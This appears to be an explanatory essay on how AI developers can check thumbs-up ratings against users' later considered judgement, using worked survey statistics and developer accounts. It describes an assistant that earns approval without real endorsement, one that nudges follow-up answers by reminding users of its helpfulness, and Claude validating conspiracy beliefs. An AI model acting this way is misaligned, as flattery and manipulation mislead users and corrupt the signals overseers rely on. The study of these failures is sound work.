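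Suppose a developer asks a random sample of users to rate an answer and later asks whether they endorse it. At first, 70% give a thumbs-up. Of those, 80% later endorse the answer, compared with 50% of the others, so overall endorsement is 71%. The developer trains the model on these ratings, and the share of thumbs-up rises to 85%. If the endorsement rate in each group stayed the same, overall endorsement would rise to about 76%. But in a new survey, only 65% of people who gave a thumbs-up endorse the answer, and overall endorsement has fallen to 63%.

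A thumbs-up was linked to endorsement before training, but training produced responses that earn a thumbs-up without leading to endorsement. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with real people. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the value of people's decisions when the assistant had been trained with hindsight, but not when it had been trained on immediate ratings.

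Product teams can break a link in the same way without training a model. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company whose past tests show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

The developer should keep some follow-up answers out of training and use them for these checks. Otherwise the model may learn to influence the follow-up answers too, for example by reminding users how helpful it has been.

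### Choosing between versions A and B

Suppose 400 users of each version answered the follow-up survey. The standard error of the difference in endorsement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400}+\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

so B's 8-point lead is about 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15 points. That is reasonable evidence for B, though a survey of this size could easily have missed a true difference of 8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting one, the developer would have needed about 575 answers per version.

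If the test had 100,000 users per version, A's one-point lead in retention would be more than four standard errors. The developer can therefore be more confident in A's retention lead than in the finding that B's users are happier on reflection. But that doesn't make retention a better measure of what is good for users.

Non-response is a bigger worry than chance. Suppose the developer invited 800 users of each version and half replied. If we assume nothing about those who didn't, B's true result could be anywhere from 46 points worse than A's to 54 points better.

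Even a moderate bias in who replies could explain the whole gap. Suppose 58% of users would endorse whichever version they used, and A's users are equally likely to reply whatever they think. If 57% of B's satisfied users reply but only 40% of its dissatisfied users do, 66% of B's replies will be endorsements. This could happen if people who were annoyed by B's candour stopped opening the developer's emails. About half of each version's users would still reply, so comparing response rates wouldn't reveal the problem.

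The bias could also favour A, if the people A misled were the ones who ignored the survey. As with ratings, reweighting can't determine the direction of the bias.

The developer can learn more by contacting 100 randomly chosen non-responders for each version and paying them to answer. Suppose 80 reply from each group, and 55% endorse A and 61% endorse B. If they are typical of the non-responders, overall endorsement is 56.5% for A and 63.5% for B. B still leads by 7 points, but the standard error has risen to about 4.3 points because the 80 people in each group now represent 400.

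If B stays within the limits and no complaint blocks it, the developer should lean towards B, but the evidence isn't strong enough to stop testing. It could release B to most users, keep a random group on A and survey more people from both. Choosing B means keeping fewer subscribers, and for a product with 10 million, one point of retention is 100,000 people. The developer could also check whether B's advantage comes mainly from personal advice, in which case it might keep A's manner for other uses. But with only 100 answers per version for a given use, the standard error would be about 7 points.

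### Is it paternalistic to choose B?

Users gave A more thumbs-up and were slightly more likely to keep using it. A developer that releases B anyway could be accused of overriding users' choices for their own good. Adults are entitled to seek comfort or let someone else decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who worry that AI can distort people's judgement, accept that users' high ratings for such conversations might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also stress that deferring isn't harmful in itself.

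The best reply is that the developer would be applying users' own later judgement, not its own opinion of what is good for them. It has to release something, and releasing A would override what users think on reflection.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Later judgement isn't always wiser. Someone might enjoy an evening of silly role-play and call it a waste of time the next morning, when they are tired and late for work. Asking more than once would show whether their opinion is stable. Also, a third of B's users didn't endorse it, and some of them might have been happier with A. The developer could serve them better by letting people choose a warmer or blunter manner, as long as the choice doesn't change the facts they are given.

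The limits on harm are harder to defend this way, because the developer sets them regardless of what users think. They need a separate justification, such as protecting other people or someone in immediate danger. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, a user's safety should come before their empowerment.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and not give an answer. This avoids replacing the user's judgement with the model's, but some people may later wish they had got a direct opinion. A developer could find out how many by testing both approaches and following up with users.

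### When the assistant shapes the later judgement

Another weakness of considered judgement is that the assistant can influence it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues summarise about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted ideas that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so a follow-up survey would probably have counted many of them as satisfied.

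The same could happen with ordinary advice. The man who sent his manager a furious email might show the assistant her cold reply. If the assistant tells him the reply proves he was right, he may endorse the original advice a month later. An A/B test doesn't remove this problem, because each version can influence its own users. B's 8-point lead could come partly from B being better at persuading people they got good advice.

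To reduce this risk, the developer can ask people what happened as well as what they think, such as whether the refund arrived or whether they are still speaking to their friend. It can also have independent reviewers check the facts in the original answers, and show the findings to a random half of respondents before asking for a verdict. Suppose 58% of respondents who don't see the findings endorse A, compared with 45% of those who do, while the figures for B are 66% and 64%. Then A's approval depended much more than B's on users not knowing about its mistakes. This method works for medical answers and tax rules, but not for questions reviewers can't check, such as whether a marriage was worth saving.

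### What developers say they do

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe parts of this procedure.

| Developer | Signals it described using | Closest thing to a check against later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs as one reward in training, and thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage in A/B tests | Said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness |
| Meta | Hearts as a reward in 2025, and for chatbot characters in 2026, annotators' choices as the main reward and engagement to judge releases | Compared hearts with retention in the second week |
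| Cursor | Whether programmers accept and keep its code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages | Counted how much code survived |
| Anthropic | A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses | Compared ratings with signs of regret, and planned interviews about wellbeing over time |

Cursor's measure comes closest to a real outcome, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work, though they may keep code with a hidden flaw. Meta compared its signal with another that flattery can also raise. Anthropic looked for regret directly, but could find it only when users expressed it in the same conversation.

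In its August 2025 post, OpenAI didn't explain how it measures whether people leave having done what they came for. It did propose a test in which its staff ask whether they would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That question is sensible, but it relies on the staff's judgement rather than the user's, so it is more open to the charge of paternalism.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. People who care most about privacy are therefore likely to have less influence on what it learns. A follow-up survey could include them if they agreed to take part.

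None of these accounts reports how often people who gave a thumbs-up still endorsed the answer weeks later. A developer could publish that figure for each kind of use, along with the survey's response rate, without revealing how its models work.
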